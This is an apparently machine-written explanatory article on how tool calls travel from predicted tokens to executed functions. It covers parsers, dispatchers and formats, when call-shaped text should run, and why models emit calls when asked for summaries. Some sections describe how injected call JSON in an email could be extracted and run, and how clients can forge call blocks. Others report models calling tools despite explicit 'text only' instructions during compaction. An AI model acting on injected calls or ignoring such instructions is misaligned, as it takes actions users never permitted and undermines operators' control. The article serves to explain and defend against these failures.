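# Tool calls as predicted text: how what a language model writes becomes an executed action

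## How a tool call travels from predicted tokens to a running function

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments, written in a format fixed in advance. It might be a request to look up the temperature in Paris, send an email to a particular address or delete a particular file. The model writes the request as part of its ordinary output. Other software finds the request, runs the function and gives the result back to the model as more text. Chat assistants use tool calls to search the web, and coding agents use them to edit files and run commands. Developers also call this "function calling" or "tool use", and the names are interchangeable for most purposes.

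So an action starts as text, and the same text can serve other purposes. A manual quotes commands, and a summary of a log may repeat calls that ran last week. A model working with such material can produce text that software executes, even though nobody asked for an action. It can also write a valid call that no program ever runs. To explain either case, we need to know what each program does between the first predicted token and the running function.

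### Predicting the next token

Text reaches a model as tokens, numbered fragments that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen family of models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". As a rule of thumb, an English token is three or four characters long. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens.

The model performs one kind of computation. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a score $z_i$ to every entry $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

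$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. A sampler draws one token from this distribution, the software appends it to the sequence, and the computation repeats on the longer sequence. The model has no separate output for actions, so the sampler draws the first token of a tool call the same way it draws any other token.

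In *The Minutiae of Tool-calling*, Can Bölük (2026) walks through this loop and wants readers to stop using the phrase "the model decided to call a tool." He is right about the sampling step, but the sampling loop does not show whether "decided" is ever a fair word for what happens inside the network.

Qwen's vocabulary consists of 151,643 fragments of text and three special tokens, which are reserved for marking structure. They mark the end of a document, the start of a conversational turn, and the end of a turn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such markers as delimiters that the model learns to parse and that have no linguistic content of their own. Other model families have more special tokens. Harmony, the format of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, uses token 200012 only to mark that a tool call is complete.

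### From a list of messages to one sequence

A developer who uses a model through a programming interface usually sends a list of the messages so far and a list of the available tools. Each message has a role, a label that shows whether the text comes from the system, the user, the model (the "assistant") or a tool. A chat template, which is a rule for combining the two lists, turns them into the single token sequence that the model receives.

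Qwen's template writes each message as a start-of-turn token, the role name, a line break, the content and an end-of-turn token, then concatenates the messages. It ends the prompt with the opening of an assistant turn, and what the model predicts next counts as its reply.

Roles are therefore a convention between the template and the model's training, and the convention varies. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, model by model, how different model families mark the same role with entirely different special-token sequences. The set of roles also differs. OpenAI's guide to the harmony format (2025) lists five, in descending order of authority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Qwen's template has no turn for tools and puts their results into what its documentation calls special user messages. DeepSeek-V4 does much the same, according to the documentation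 of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server (the software that runs a model and turns its raw tokens into a structured reply). In these two models, only a pair of tags inside a user turn distinguishes what a tool returned from what a user typed.

The list of tools also becomes text. Each definition gives a function's name, a description in plain language and a schema of the arguments it takes and their types. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's servers place the definitions in the system message, "in a syntax the model has been trained on", so developers pay for them as input tokens. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template that holds the definitions for Claude models. The template begins "In this environment you have access to a set of tools" and includes a notice to the model that its output will be parsed with regular expressions, which are search patterns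 for text. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, also describes converting definitions to a special format and adding them to the input text.

A schema in a prompt influences the model's predictions, as any other text in the prompt does, but doesn't constrain the output by itself. Bölük compares it to documentation, because validation happens in the developer's code, or in the server if the provider has switched on strict decoding. Strict decoding restricts each next token to what the schema allows.

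### One weather lookup, stage by stage

*Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, contains an example short enough to follow in full. A user asks Hermes 2 Pro, an eight-billion-parameter model tuned for tool calls, for the temperature in Paris. In the strings below, words in capitals stand in for the format's real markers.

It begins with an ordinary Python function, `get_current_temperature`, which takes a location and a unit. A helper program derives a definition from the function's signature and its comments. With the descriptions cut short, it comes to this:

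```
{"type": "function", "function": {
  "name": "get_current_temperature",
  "description": "Temperature now",
  "parameters": {"type": "object", "properties": {
    "location": {"type": "string", "description": "City, Country"},
    "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
  "required": ["location", "unit"]}}}
```

This notation is JSON, a common way of writing structured data as text. The chat template now copies the definition into the system message. In Qwen's template, which is close to the Hermes one, the relevant stretch of the prompt looks roughly like this:

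```
# Tools
You may call one or more functions ...
TOOLS-OPEN
{"type": "function", "function": {"name": "get_current_temperature", ...}}
TOOLS-CLOSE
For each call, write: CALL-OPENS {"name": ..., "arguments": ...} CALL-CLOSES
```

The user's question follows, then the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The prompt already contains a blank specimen of a tool call, and the model's continuation fills it in:

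```
CALL-OPENS
{"arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"},
 "name": "get_current_temperature"}
CALL-CLOSES TURN-ENDS
```

The model supplied France and Celsius, which nobody had mentioned, with help from a system message asking for the customary local unit. At this point, the output is still a sequence of tokens like any other. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, from the documentation for its Dynamo serving software, prints the output for a similar question about New York one token at a time: the opening tag, a line break, a brace with a quotation mark, the word "name", and so on to the closing tag.

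Next comes the parser, the code that searches model output for tool calls and extracts the name and arguments. In the vLLM parser for this format the procedure is short. The code checks whether the opening tag occurs anywhere in the output, and if it does not, the whole output goes back as an ordinary message. If it does, a regular expression picks out whatever stands between the tags, a JSON reader turns that string into data, and the code copies the name and the arguments into a new object. Any text before the first tag stays behind as message text. (If the JSON is malformed, everything reverts to message text.) Run on the Paris output, the parser yields the structured `tool_calls` field that developers know from programming interfaces:

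```
"tool_calls": [{"type": "function", "function": {
  "name": "get_current_temperature",
  "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Paris, France\", \"unit\": \"celsius\"}"}}]
```

The server also attaches an identifier so that a later result can be matched to this call. The parser is usually part of the inference server, as it is here. Some agent frameworks (the programs around a model that send it messages, run its tools and return the results) include their own parser for servers that return raw text. For example, adk_model's *tool_call_parser.rs*, a component of one such framework, recognises seven formats.

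The framework's dispatcher takes over from there. It is the part that runs the function named in an extracted call, and it can be very plain. Sample code in Qwen's *Function Calling* looks the name up and applies whatever it finds to the arguments, which for this request amounts to:

```
get_function_by_name("get_current_temperature")(location="Paris, France", unit="celsius")
```

OpenAI's sample dispatcher handles looking up information and sending it out in the same list of cases. If the function name is `get_weather`, it fetches the weather; if the name is `send_email`, it sends the email; for any other name, it raises an error.

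The function runs and returns 22. Hugging Face's demonstration function is hard-coded to return that number for any city, with a comment that a real function should probably check. The framework appends the result to the message list as the string `"22"` under the role of a tool. The template then renders the longer list into a new sequence, and the model predicts again, this time producing "The temperature in Paris, France right now is 22°C."

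### The agent loop

One round of this process is enough to produce a weather report, and an agent repeats it many times. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the standard pattern as a loop controlled by the reason the model stopped. The application sends the tools and the user's message. If the reply has the stop reason `tool_use`, the application runs each requested tool, adds the model's reply and the results to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation again. The loop ends on any other stop reason, whether the model has finished its answer, declined, or reached a length limit.

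The model keeps nothing between rounds except what is in the next prompt. That prompt includes every earlier call and result as text, so in a long session it may contain dozens of calls in the expected format.

Generation has to stop at the end of the call, because a model trained on transcripts of tool use has seen results follow calls and could well go on to write a plausible result of its own. Harmony's call-complete token signals the server to stop generating. An older Claude format, described in Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, used ordinary text instead. Developers registered the closing tag of the call block as a stop sequence. Client code intercepted the output at that tag, ran the function and pasted the result into a results block, and the model continued from there. Tool calls still follow these steps, though the implementation is now tidier.

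Software can also start a tool call for the model. When a developer requires a tool call, Anthropic's interface fills in the beginning of the assistant's message, and the model continues from there.

### Native formats

The `tool_calls` field is often the server's translation of what the model wrote, though people who work with these systems often picture it as the model's own text. The table shows the Paris request in three native formats, again with markers in capitals.

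| Format | Example models | The request as the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside tags | Hermes 2 Pro, Qwen2.5 | CALL-OPENS `{"name": "get_current_temperature", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}` CALL-CLOSES |
| Harmony | gpt-oss | CHANNEL `commentary to=functions.get_current_temperature` TYPE `json` CONTENT `{"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}` CALL-COMPLETE |
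| Invoke blocks (XML style) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | CALLS-OPEN INVOKE `name="get_current_temperature"` PARAMETER `name="location"` Paris, France PARAMETER-ENDS PARAMETER `name="unit"` celsius PARAMETER-ENDS INVOKE-ENDS CALLS-CLOSE |

In harmony, the function's name is in the message header, as an address, and only the arguments are JSON. In the invoke style, the instructions that vLLM reproduces for DeepSeek-V3.2 tell the model to write plain values without quotation marks and to use JSON only for lists and nested objects. A request like the one for Paris therefore contains no JSON until the server creates it.

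There are many more than three formats. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* lists twenty parser names, counting one alias and one bare fallback, for formats that include Python-style lists for Llama 4 and Google's own syntax for Gemma 4. Formats also change within a model family. Qwen2.5 writes JSON inside tags, while Qwen3.5 writes nested XML-style tags, and DeepSeek went through three formats between V3 and V3.2. An operator has to match the parser to the specific model because the model learned its format and the server cannot simply switch it to another.

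Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, draws the same division between model, server and framework, but claims that OpenAI's models are an exception because they write the interface's JSON natively and need no translation. OpenAI's documentation does not support this claim. OpenAI's open models write in the harmony format, and according to the harmony guide, the inference software handles the formatting for developers who use the models through an interface. For its hosted models, OpenAI mentions only that they were trained on a syntax for tool definitions, and does not say that this syntax is the JSON developers see.

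A tool call also doesn't have to look technical. Bölük had models play a game of cracking a five-digit keypad code, and compared several conventional tool interfaces with one that offered no tools. In the version without tools, the model replied with a magnifying-glass emoji, a position and a digit to test a guess, or a key emoji and the full code to submit it, and a few lines of code acted on the reply. The model won all ten games this way. Claude Opus could match that score through native tool calls, but used two to three times as many tokens. Ten games is a small sample, and Bölük himself uses native calls when there are more than a couple of tools. But the experiment is a fair demonstration that a string counts as a tool call because the prompt and the program reading the output follow the same convention.

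### How models learn to write calls

Qwen's base models, trained on general text, do not know the chat template and learn it in later training. *Toolformer* (2023, cited in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, 2026), an early landmark in tool use, claimed in its subtitle that language models "can teach themselves to use tools". Another landmark, ReAct (2022), set a pattern that *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) still trains into its search agent: the model reasons over the evidence it has, acts to get more, and revises its plan when the result arrives.

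Current practice mostly starts with supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on worked examples. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses 30,395 of them. Each is a complete episode rendered as one sequence: system text, the user's task, tool schemas, the assistant's messages, the calls that ran, what came back, and the final answer. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\sum_{t \in A_n} \ln P_\theta\big(x_{n,t} \,\big|\, x_{n,1}, \dots, x_{n,t-1}\big)$$

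where $N$ is the number of episodes, $A_n$ is the set of positions in episode $n$ that the assistant wrote, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the actual token $x_{n,t}$ at position $t$ after everything before it. In words: adjust the model until the assistant's tokens become likely in their context. Tool results stay in that context, but the sum skips them, so the model gets practice at writing calls and at responding to results, and none at forging the results. *ActICL* (2026) and *PACT* (2026) exclude tool outputs in the same way. The format in training must also be the one the model will meet in use, which is why *HyperTool* (2026) converts every example into the chat and tool format of its live system.

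The formula treats a call as it treats a sentence of prose. Both are assistant tokens to make more probable, given what came before.

*ActICL* gets its examples by having each model generate its own attempts and keeping only those with valid calls and fully correct answers, about 4,000 per model. But *PACT* points out that copying good examples ties the model to the sequence of calls in the data, when a task may have several sound ones.

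Reinforcement learning loosens that tie. The model writes calls, software runs them, and training adjusts the model's probabilities using a reward based on the result. *ThunderSync* (2026) surveys such training, from web search and control of mobile devices to software agents that learn from whether their code executes. *WeAgent-MMSearch* uses both methods in the usual order, with demonstrations first to teach basic tool use and then reinforcement learning to find better strategies.

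This training gives models habits specific to particular tools. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because it was trained on thousands of successful uses of those exact schemas. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browser and a Python tool, and advises developers who rebuild them to keep the original format.

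### Where the model's part ends

Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own," and Hugging Face tells its readers that they are responsible for handling the call. For some tools, such as web search, a program separate from the model still runs the call, but it does so on Anthropic's servers, and the developer may see the call only after it has finished.

Claude never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the schema and whatever comes back. In the Paris example, the model wrote a request for the current temperature, but the function that ran did not measure it. If the developer had attached the same name to a function that deletes a folder, the model would have written the same string, and the call would have deleted the folder.

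## When text that looks like a tool call is one: form, place, origin and permission

The same request for the temperature in Paris, character for character, could also appear in a programming manual, a log of last week's calls or an email from a stranger, where nobody would want software to run it. All of these are tool-call-shaped text, meaning text that has the form of a tool call, regardless of who wrote it or whether anything runs it. Whether software should run it depends on four conditions, each of which can fail on its own.

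A text has the *form* of a call if a parser can extract a function name and arguments from it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models learn how tools behave by using them, gives the usual definition in symbols. A call $c$ to a tool and its result $r_i$ are

$$c = \langle n_i, \mathrm{args}_i \rangle, \qquad r_i = e_i(\mathrm{args}_i)$$

where $n_i$ is the tool's name, $e_i$ is its function, and the arguments must conform to its schema. Form is relative to a parser. Harmony's markers mean nothing to a parser for the Hermes format, and some parsers accept bare JSON with no markers at all.

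Text is in the right *place* if it appears where the format puts calls, and not in prose or quoted material. Some formats mark this place explicitly. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes one in which every assistant message has a recipient: `self` for private reasoning, the name of a tool and function for a call, and `user` for the final answer. Call markup in a message to `user` would have the right form but be in the wrong place. Place is harder to judge in formats that rely on tags, because a call may follow ordinary sentences in the same reply.

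The *origin* condition holds if the model produced the text in this turn. It fails for text from an earlier turn, from a user, or from a client, the application that sends requests to the server. The text itself doesn't show where it came from, so evidence of origin has to come from elsewhere. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted strings that accompany replies from its Gemini models. When a client sends a Gemini 3 function call back as part of the history, it must include the signature, or the request fails. Google says the signatures are meant to preserve the model's reasoning between steps, but they can also serve as evidence of origin, because a call that the model did not write has no signature of its own.

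*Permission* requires that the developer offered the tool and that the action falls within the task. A program can check the first condition against a list of offered tools. The second takes judgement, because people leave things unstated and sometimes give conflicting instructions. The Model Spec, a rulebook that OpenAI (2025) publishes for its models' behaviour, therefore gives each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents have to fill in details themselves while controlling side effects in the world. Choosing Celsius for the Paris forecast was such a detail, but emailing the forecast to the user's colleagues would have been a new action.

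Parsing discards most of the information needed to check these conditions. The object that the vLLM parser builds contains a name and arguments, but no record of the sentences around the call, who composed it or what the user wanted, so the dispatcher that receives the object can't check any of these. Code that tests only form therefore treats every string that parses as if it were also in the right place, newly composed by the model and permitted. These assumptions usually hold, because a model with tools mostly writes in the call format when it is requesting something, but they are much less reliable when the conversation is about tool calls.

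### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) introduces the distinction with two sentences. In "Jim went to Paris", the word "Jim" refers to a person, and in "'Jim' has three letters", it refers to a word. Similarly, a model uses a call to `delete_file` when it writes the call because someone wants a file deleted, but only mentions it when it writes the same call in a manual as an example.

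Quotation marks are an unreliable test because quotation often goes unmarked. People say "My name is Donald" aloud without any sign that they are quoting a name, and writers substitute italics, bold or indentation for quotation marks. An expression can also be used and mentioned at once, as when a newspaper builds a court's exact words into its own sentence. Similarly, if a user asks an agent to rerun the command on line 40 of a log, the agent's copy of the old text is also a new request to run the command.

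Even when text is marked as an example, software may discard the marks. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes experiments whose parser first removes any code fence, the marker that writers put around sample code, and tries to read the whole reply as JSON. If that fails, it scans for the first balanced JSON object, taking account of quotation marks inside the JSON but not around it. This is sensible in an experiment that asks the model for a JSON object and nothing else, but in an agent that also writes documentation, the same code would extract a sample call from a tutorial.

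Developers give models rules for handling quoted material in their input. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early version of the spec, which required models to treat instructions inside quoted text, JSON or tool outputs as information by default. Muse Glimmer's training data wraps outside material in markers that label it untrusted. These measures may affect what the model writes, but they don't let the parser tell a quoted call from one meant to be executed.

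### A promise on stage

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1962) called a sentence a performative if saying it performs an action instead of describing one. Saying "I do" at a wedding marries the speaker, and saying "I bet you sixpence" makes a bet if someone takes it. A tool call resembles a performative because writing it in the right circumstances causes the action to happen.

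Austin insisted that the words alone are not enough. There must be an accepted procedure, the people and circumstances must suit it, and everyone must carry it out correctly and completely. If any of this is missing, the act misfires, meaning it doesn't take effect. (Two further rules concern sincerity and follow-through, but someone who makes a promise without meaning to keep it has still promised.) In one of his examples, a person walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle and proclaims, "I name this ship the *Mr. Stalin*." The ship is still unnamed, because nobody had chosen this person to name it.

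A promise made by an actor on stage fails in a different way. It binds nobody, however well the actor speaks the line. Austin calls such a performative "in a peculiar way hollow or void", and he later groups quotation and recitation with acting.

Three of the four conditions fit this account fairly well. Form corresponds to the correct words, the stage is an example of the wrong place, and the self-appointed namer of the ship lacks permission. Origin corresponds more loosely to the requirement that certain people speak the words. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how designers of earlier software agents based the message languages KQML and FIPA-ACL directly on the theory of speech acts, with labels such as *inform*, *request* and *propose*. The tool-call formats in the last section have markers for making a request but none for quoting one.

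People can tell from context whether a promise is real. A theatre audience, for example, knows that the actors in a wedding scene aren't getting married. A parser processes characters, so it can use such context only if it receives it as explicit data.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that speech can't have a marker reserved for serious use, because jokers and actors would immediately borrow it to make their performances more realistic. R. M. Hare replied that a society could adopt a convention under which a certain expression always counts, even on stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes this exchange. A parser that checks only form applies Hare's convention to tool calls. If a model repeats a log that contains a tool call, it can copy the marker too, as Davidson would expect, and the call still runs.

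Mitchell Green argues against Hare that no convention can make a speaker intend to assert something. He is right about assertion, but a program can run a call that nobody intended. Green's *Assertion and Convention* offers a better human comparison, a shopper who clicks a "pay now" button by accident. The click may commit the shopper to paying, even though the shopper has promised nothing.

The parallel between tool calls and Austin's speech acts is weakest in their consequences. If someone without the authority to name a ship tries to do so, the act misfires and the ship still has no name. But if a dispatcher runs an unauthorized call to delete a file, the file is gone, and ruling the call void afterward will not restore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can retract a claim but cannot take back a punch, and sending an email is more like the punch in this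 respect.

Philosophers also disagree about whether language models perform speech acts. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites arguments that they cannot, and a narrower view that they may be capable only of assertions. The four conditions apply either way, because origin requires only that the model produced the text, regardless of intent.

### Six invented cases

Imagine an office assistant with tools for looking up the weather, reading mail, sending email and deleting files. Its format puts calls between tags.

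- A user asks for a tutorial on the tools. The model includes a sample `delete_file` call, tags and all, in a code block.
- A user asks for an exact copy of one line from a log. The line contains last week's `send_email` call with its tags, and the model's reply consists of that line alone.
- A user asks for a summary of an email. The email contains the JSON for a `send_email` call, without tags, and the model copies it into the summary.
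- A user asks for the weather in Oslo. The model writes the right name and arguments, but as bare JSON in the prose field of its reply.
- The model writes a well-formed call to `make_payment`, a tool that the developer never offered.
- A user asks for the weather in Oslo, and the client inserts a finished call block into the conversation as if the model had written it.

| Case | Form | Place | Origin | Permission |
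|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample call in a tutorial | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Repeated log line | Yes | No, but only the user's request shows this | Yes | No |
| Call JSON copied from an email | Only if the parser accepts bare JSON | No | Yes | No |
| Correct call in the prose field | Only if the parser accepts bare JSON | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool never offered | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Call block from the client | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

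Place is not always visible in the output. In the log line example, the reply has no code block or surrounding sentence, so it is identical to a real request to send that email. To identify the line as a quotation, a program would have to check what the user asked for.

The email passes the origin test even though a stranger composed the JSON, because the model generated those tokens in this turn. Any mark of origin on the model's reply would be genuine, but it wouldn't prove that the wording or the idea came from the model.

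The copied email and the Oslo request in the prose field differ only in permission. A parser that accepts bare JSON to recover the weather lookup will also extract the stranger's email call, unless something else checks whether the call fits the task. Some systems need this kind of recovery. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system for running engineering simulations, found that Qwen 2.5-Coder models put their calls in the text field instead of the structured one. The system's recovery code tries to read the whole text as JSON, then looks inside code fences, then takes the first block in braces, and finally repairs truncated JSON. That is reasonable where nearly every JSON object in a reply is a request, but it would be riskier in an assistant that reads strangers' mail.

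If software doesn't recover tool calls that the parser misses, intended calls are lost. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), 64 test episodes for one model ended because its reply seemed to contain no tool call. In 60 of them, the reply was itself a tool call, written in an XML-like format that Ollama, the software serving the model, did not parse. The same model wrote calls that parsed normally in 202 of its 277 replies, so it could produce a working format but occasionally used another. *AGIBenchmark* left the scores unchanged and commented that they mainly reflect how well this model's format matched this version of the parser.

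Whether the `make_payment` call runs depends on the dispatcher. OpenAI's sample dispatcher would reject the name. One that searches every function in the program might find a function by that name that the model was never offered, and run it. Models do invent tools, as *Empty Commitments* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.

A client may insert a call block without malicious intent. The developer who posted *Preemptive tool calling on gemini 3* on a Google forum ran useful tools before prompting the model, then inserted matching calls into the history to save time and money. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* provides a value that skips the signature check for calls the interface did not generate, for use only as a last resort. In the Oslo case, the user still gets the forecast they wanted, but anyone reading the session transcript would wrongly conclude that the model made the request.

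### Is a call whatever the dispatcher runs?

A programmer might find all of this unnecessary and define a tool call as whatever the dispatcher runs. This definition is easy to apply and focuses on effects, which are what people care about when they lose a file.

Defining a tool call as whatever the dispatcher runs also means that the dispatcher can never misclassify text. The sample from the tutorial becomes a call if the dispatcher runs it, and the user can't complain of a missed call if the Oslo request sits unparsed in the prose field. *AGIBenchmark*'s finding that 60 replies were unparsed tool calls would contradict itself. The definition also doesn't distinguish a client's forgery from the model's own request, or a payment the user wanted from one that nobody permitted, if the dispatcher runs both. A defender of the definition could add that some calls are mistaken, forged or unauthorised,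 but would then need place, origin and permission to identify them.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered a similar claim, that the law is whatever the courts say it is. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he compares a court to the official scorer of a game. The scorer's rulings are final, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. If a drunken scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong. If the rule were simply whatever the scorer said, no ruling could be right or wrong, and the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". A dispatcher's decisions can likewise be final and still be wrong.

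Hart grants that rules have unclear edges. A call that breaks off after the function name, as many of the lost calls in *AGIBenchmark* did, is a borderline case that parsers may reasonably handle differently, but the tutorial's sample is not borderline. Hart also accepts that a game can change. When *PDE-Agents* began accepting JSON in the text field, it changed what counts as the right place in its system.

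In software, a specification serves as the scoring rule. Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, argues that the "naked strings" of a language do not determine when a program is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains his view that a description becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. If the artefact does not match the specification, the artefact is at fault. A format's documentation can have this authority over how a parser checks form and place, but permission comes from the developer and the user. A parser may therefore follow its specification exactly and still pass on a call that nobody wanted. In that case, the specification needs revision because it does not capture what its users intended.

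## Why a model asked only for a summary may answer with another tool call

A model can write a new tool call even when asked for plain text. This can happen after an agent has worked for a long time and its software asks for a summary of the work so far. Unlike a model that copies an old call out of a log at the user's request, a model that does this isn't following the request.

Agents need such summaries because file contents and test output quickly fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Compaction replaces the long transcript with a summary so that the agent can continue. If the model replies with a tool call instead, there is no summary, and the agent may lose track of everything it has done.

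### The Koog case

Denis Domanskii, an engineer at the software company JetBrains, describes this problem in *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction* (July 2025). He was testing an agent built on Koog, the company's open-source agent framework. The agent was working on a real bug report about a mathematics library that misread fractions. For about 100 messages it explored the code, wrote tests and tried fixes. When the context window filled up, Koog prompted the model for the key facts about the session, which would replace the history. The agent then started the whole task over.

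Domanskii found that when Koog prompted the model for key facts about the project's structure, the model wrote a call to a tool named `report_plan`. The compression code was written to handle prose, so it stored the text of the call as if it were a fact about the project.

He then varied the request:

- He sent an empty tool list. The model replied with a call to `read_dir`, a tool it no longer had.
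- He made the request for a summary the system prompt and moved the original system prompt, which told the model to act as a developer, into a user message. The calls continued.
- He joined all the messages into one string, with his own tags around each former call and result, and sent it as a single user message. The system prompt asked for a summary of the text inside the tags. The model wrote a summary at once.

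Along the way, one reply half complied. The model called `write_file` to create `summary.txt`, with the summary as the file's contents.

The empty tool list shows that a model can write a tool call even with no tool definitions in its prompt. It could have taken the name `read_dir` from earlier calls in the transcript. Tool definitions may still make this failure more likely.

The result of moving the summary request to the system prompt is evidence against the idea that the original system prompt simply outranked the request. This is a weaker test, because the old instruction to solve the task was still in the conversation, now as a user message.

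The request did influence the output, because the model wrote a summary, but it put the summary in a `write_file` call instead of a plain reply. Coding agents deliver most of their work by writing files, so the model could have been imitating this transcript or following a habit from training.

The single-string trial is the most informative. Its prompt still contained the text of the old calls, so a hundred messages of calls and results are not enough by themselves to produce another call. Something about how the prompt presented them also mattered. But Domanskii removed the calls' native markers and separate turns, removed the developer prompt's role, and moved the request to the front, all in the same trial. Any of these changes might have made the difference.

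This was one debugging session on one task, and Domanskii stopped when something worked. His post doesn't name the model or give the number of times he ran each version. Because a sampler draws tokens at random, a single reply per version would be weak evidence. The case shows that the failure can happen and can persist after two obvious fixes, but not how often it happens.

Domanskii's explanation is that the session had become an accidental few-shot prompt. In few-shot prompting, a developer puts worked examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern. Here, every example was a message followed by a tool call. He also says the model's attention had locked onto this pattern, but that is a guess, because he did not examine the model's internals.

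Even with a proper summary, the resumed agent began exploring the project again. Domanskii fixed this by inserting an assistant message saying that the agent had been working on the task and had needed to compress its memory. A user message then told it to continue.

### The same problem in Claude Code

Outsiders know how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles compaction because its source code leaked. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed that a release had included internal source code and blamed a packaging error.

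*Auto-Compaction*, a chapter on Zhang Handong's website, explains the code. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, the software reserves 20,000 for the summary and another 13,000 as a buffer, so compaction starts at about 167,000 tokens.

When Claude Code asks the model for a summary, it reuses the system prompt, tools and messages of the main conversation and adds the request at the end, according to Jonathan Barazany's *Claude Code's Compaction Engine* (2026). This saves money because providers cache the processed form of a prompt and charge less when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), an account of building the agent Manus, gives the price for Claude Sonnet as $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3 per million uncached ones. Tool definitions usually sit near the front of the prompt, so removing them makes nearly all of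 it uncached. Barazany reports that Anthropic tested a separate system prompt for summaries, and 98% of those requests missed the cache.

The model therefore gets the request for a summary in the same context as its ordinary work, after a long series of calls and with every tool still declared. To counter this, the prompt opens with "CRITICAL: Respond with TEXT ONLY. Do NOT call any tools." It then lists tools by name, warns that the software will reject any call and that the model will fail the task, and repeats the ban at the end. The software also refuses every call during compaction, so a stray call can prevent the summary from being written but cannot change a file.

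A programmer's comment in *source dump of claude code*, a public copy of the leaked files, explains the strong wording. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes attempted a tool call despite a weaker instruction at the end of the prompt, and the request then fell back to a second method. According to the comment, this happened 2.79% of the time on Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.01% on Sonnet 4.5.

These percentages count fallbacks, which are not quite the same as tool calls. The first method allows the model one reply, and the logging code in the *source dump of claude code* records a fallback if that reply contains no text or the request ends in an error. The log entry does not show whether the model attempted a call, so the percentages could include errors and empty replies, and may miss calls that came with text. The programmer attributes the fallbacks to attempted calls, which is plausible. If other faults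 affected both models about equally, the rate on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that those faults account for no more than about 0.01%.

After a fallback, compaction can still succeed, because the second method asks for the summary again, with a short system prompt about summarising, reasoning switched off and usually only a file-reading tool declared. *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, another analysis, therefore overstates the harm when it calls 2.79% a failure rate. The comment says only that the stronger wording prevents the wasted turn. It gives no rate for afterwards, so it doesn't show that the wording made the problem negligible, as *Auto-Compaction* says. It also gives no sample size.

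The comparison is still useful because both models ran in the same framework, where sessions contain many calls and declared tools whichever model is running. Repetition and the tool list alone therefore cannot explain why one model fell back about 280 times as often as the other. One difference between the models may be reasoning, since the comment links the problem to models with "adaptive thinking", which adjust how much they reason before they reply.

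Anthropic now also offers compaction as a service on its own servers. The default prompt in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Compaction* is a request for a summary inside a pair of tags, with no ban on tool calls. *Compaction overview* points developers to instructions for cases where no summary comes back, but doesn't explain what causes them. The servers may block tool calls another way, so the lack of a ban in the prompt is not evidence that newer models have stopped making them when asked for a summary.

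### How a change in scores becomes a change in behaviour

Rates of 2.79% and 0.01% can come from the same mechanism with different scores. Suppose that the first token of the reply must open either a call, with score $z_c$, or prose, with score $z_p$. At a temperature of 1, the formula for next-token probabilities reduces to

$$p_{\text{call}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_c}+e^{z_p}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}, \qquad g = z_p - z_c$$

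The gap $g$ is the log-odds in favour of prose. If $g = 3.55$, then $e^{g}$ is about 34.8 and the chance of a call is 1 in 35.8, or about 2.8%. If $g = 9.2$, then $e^{g}$ is about 9,900 and the chance is about 0.01%. These gaps are illustrative, calculated backwards from the two published rates rather than measured.

The same influence can have very different effects on two models. Suppose a long run of earlier calls lowers the gap by 2. In a model whose gap starts at 3.55, the chance of a call rises from 2.8% to 17.5%. In a model whose gap starts at 9.2, it rises from 0.01% to 0.07%, which few developers would notice. Either model would call a tool 97% of the time only if its gap fell to about −3.5.

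In a real reply, the model may reason at length or write a sentence of prose before it opens a call. The overall rate of 2.79% could also come from a small chance of a call in every session, or from a few sessions in which a call was almost certain.

### Repetition in the context

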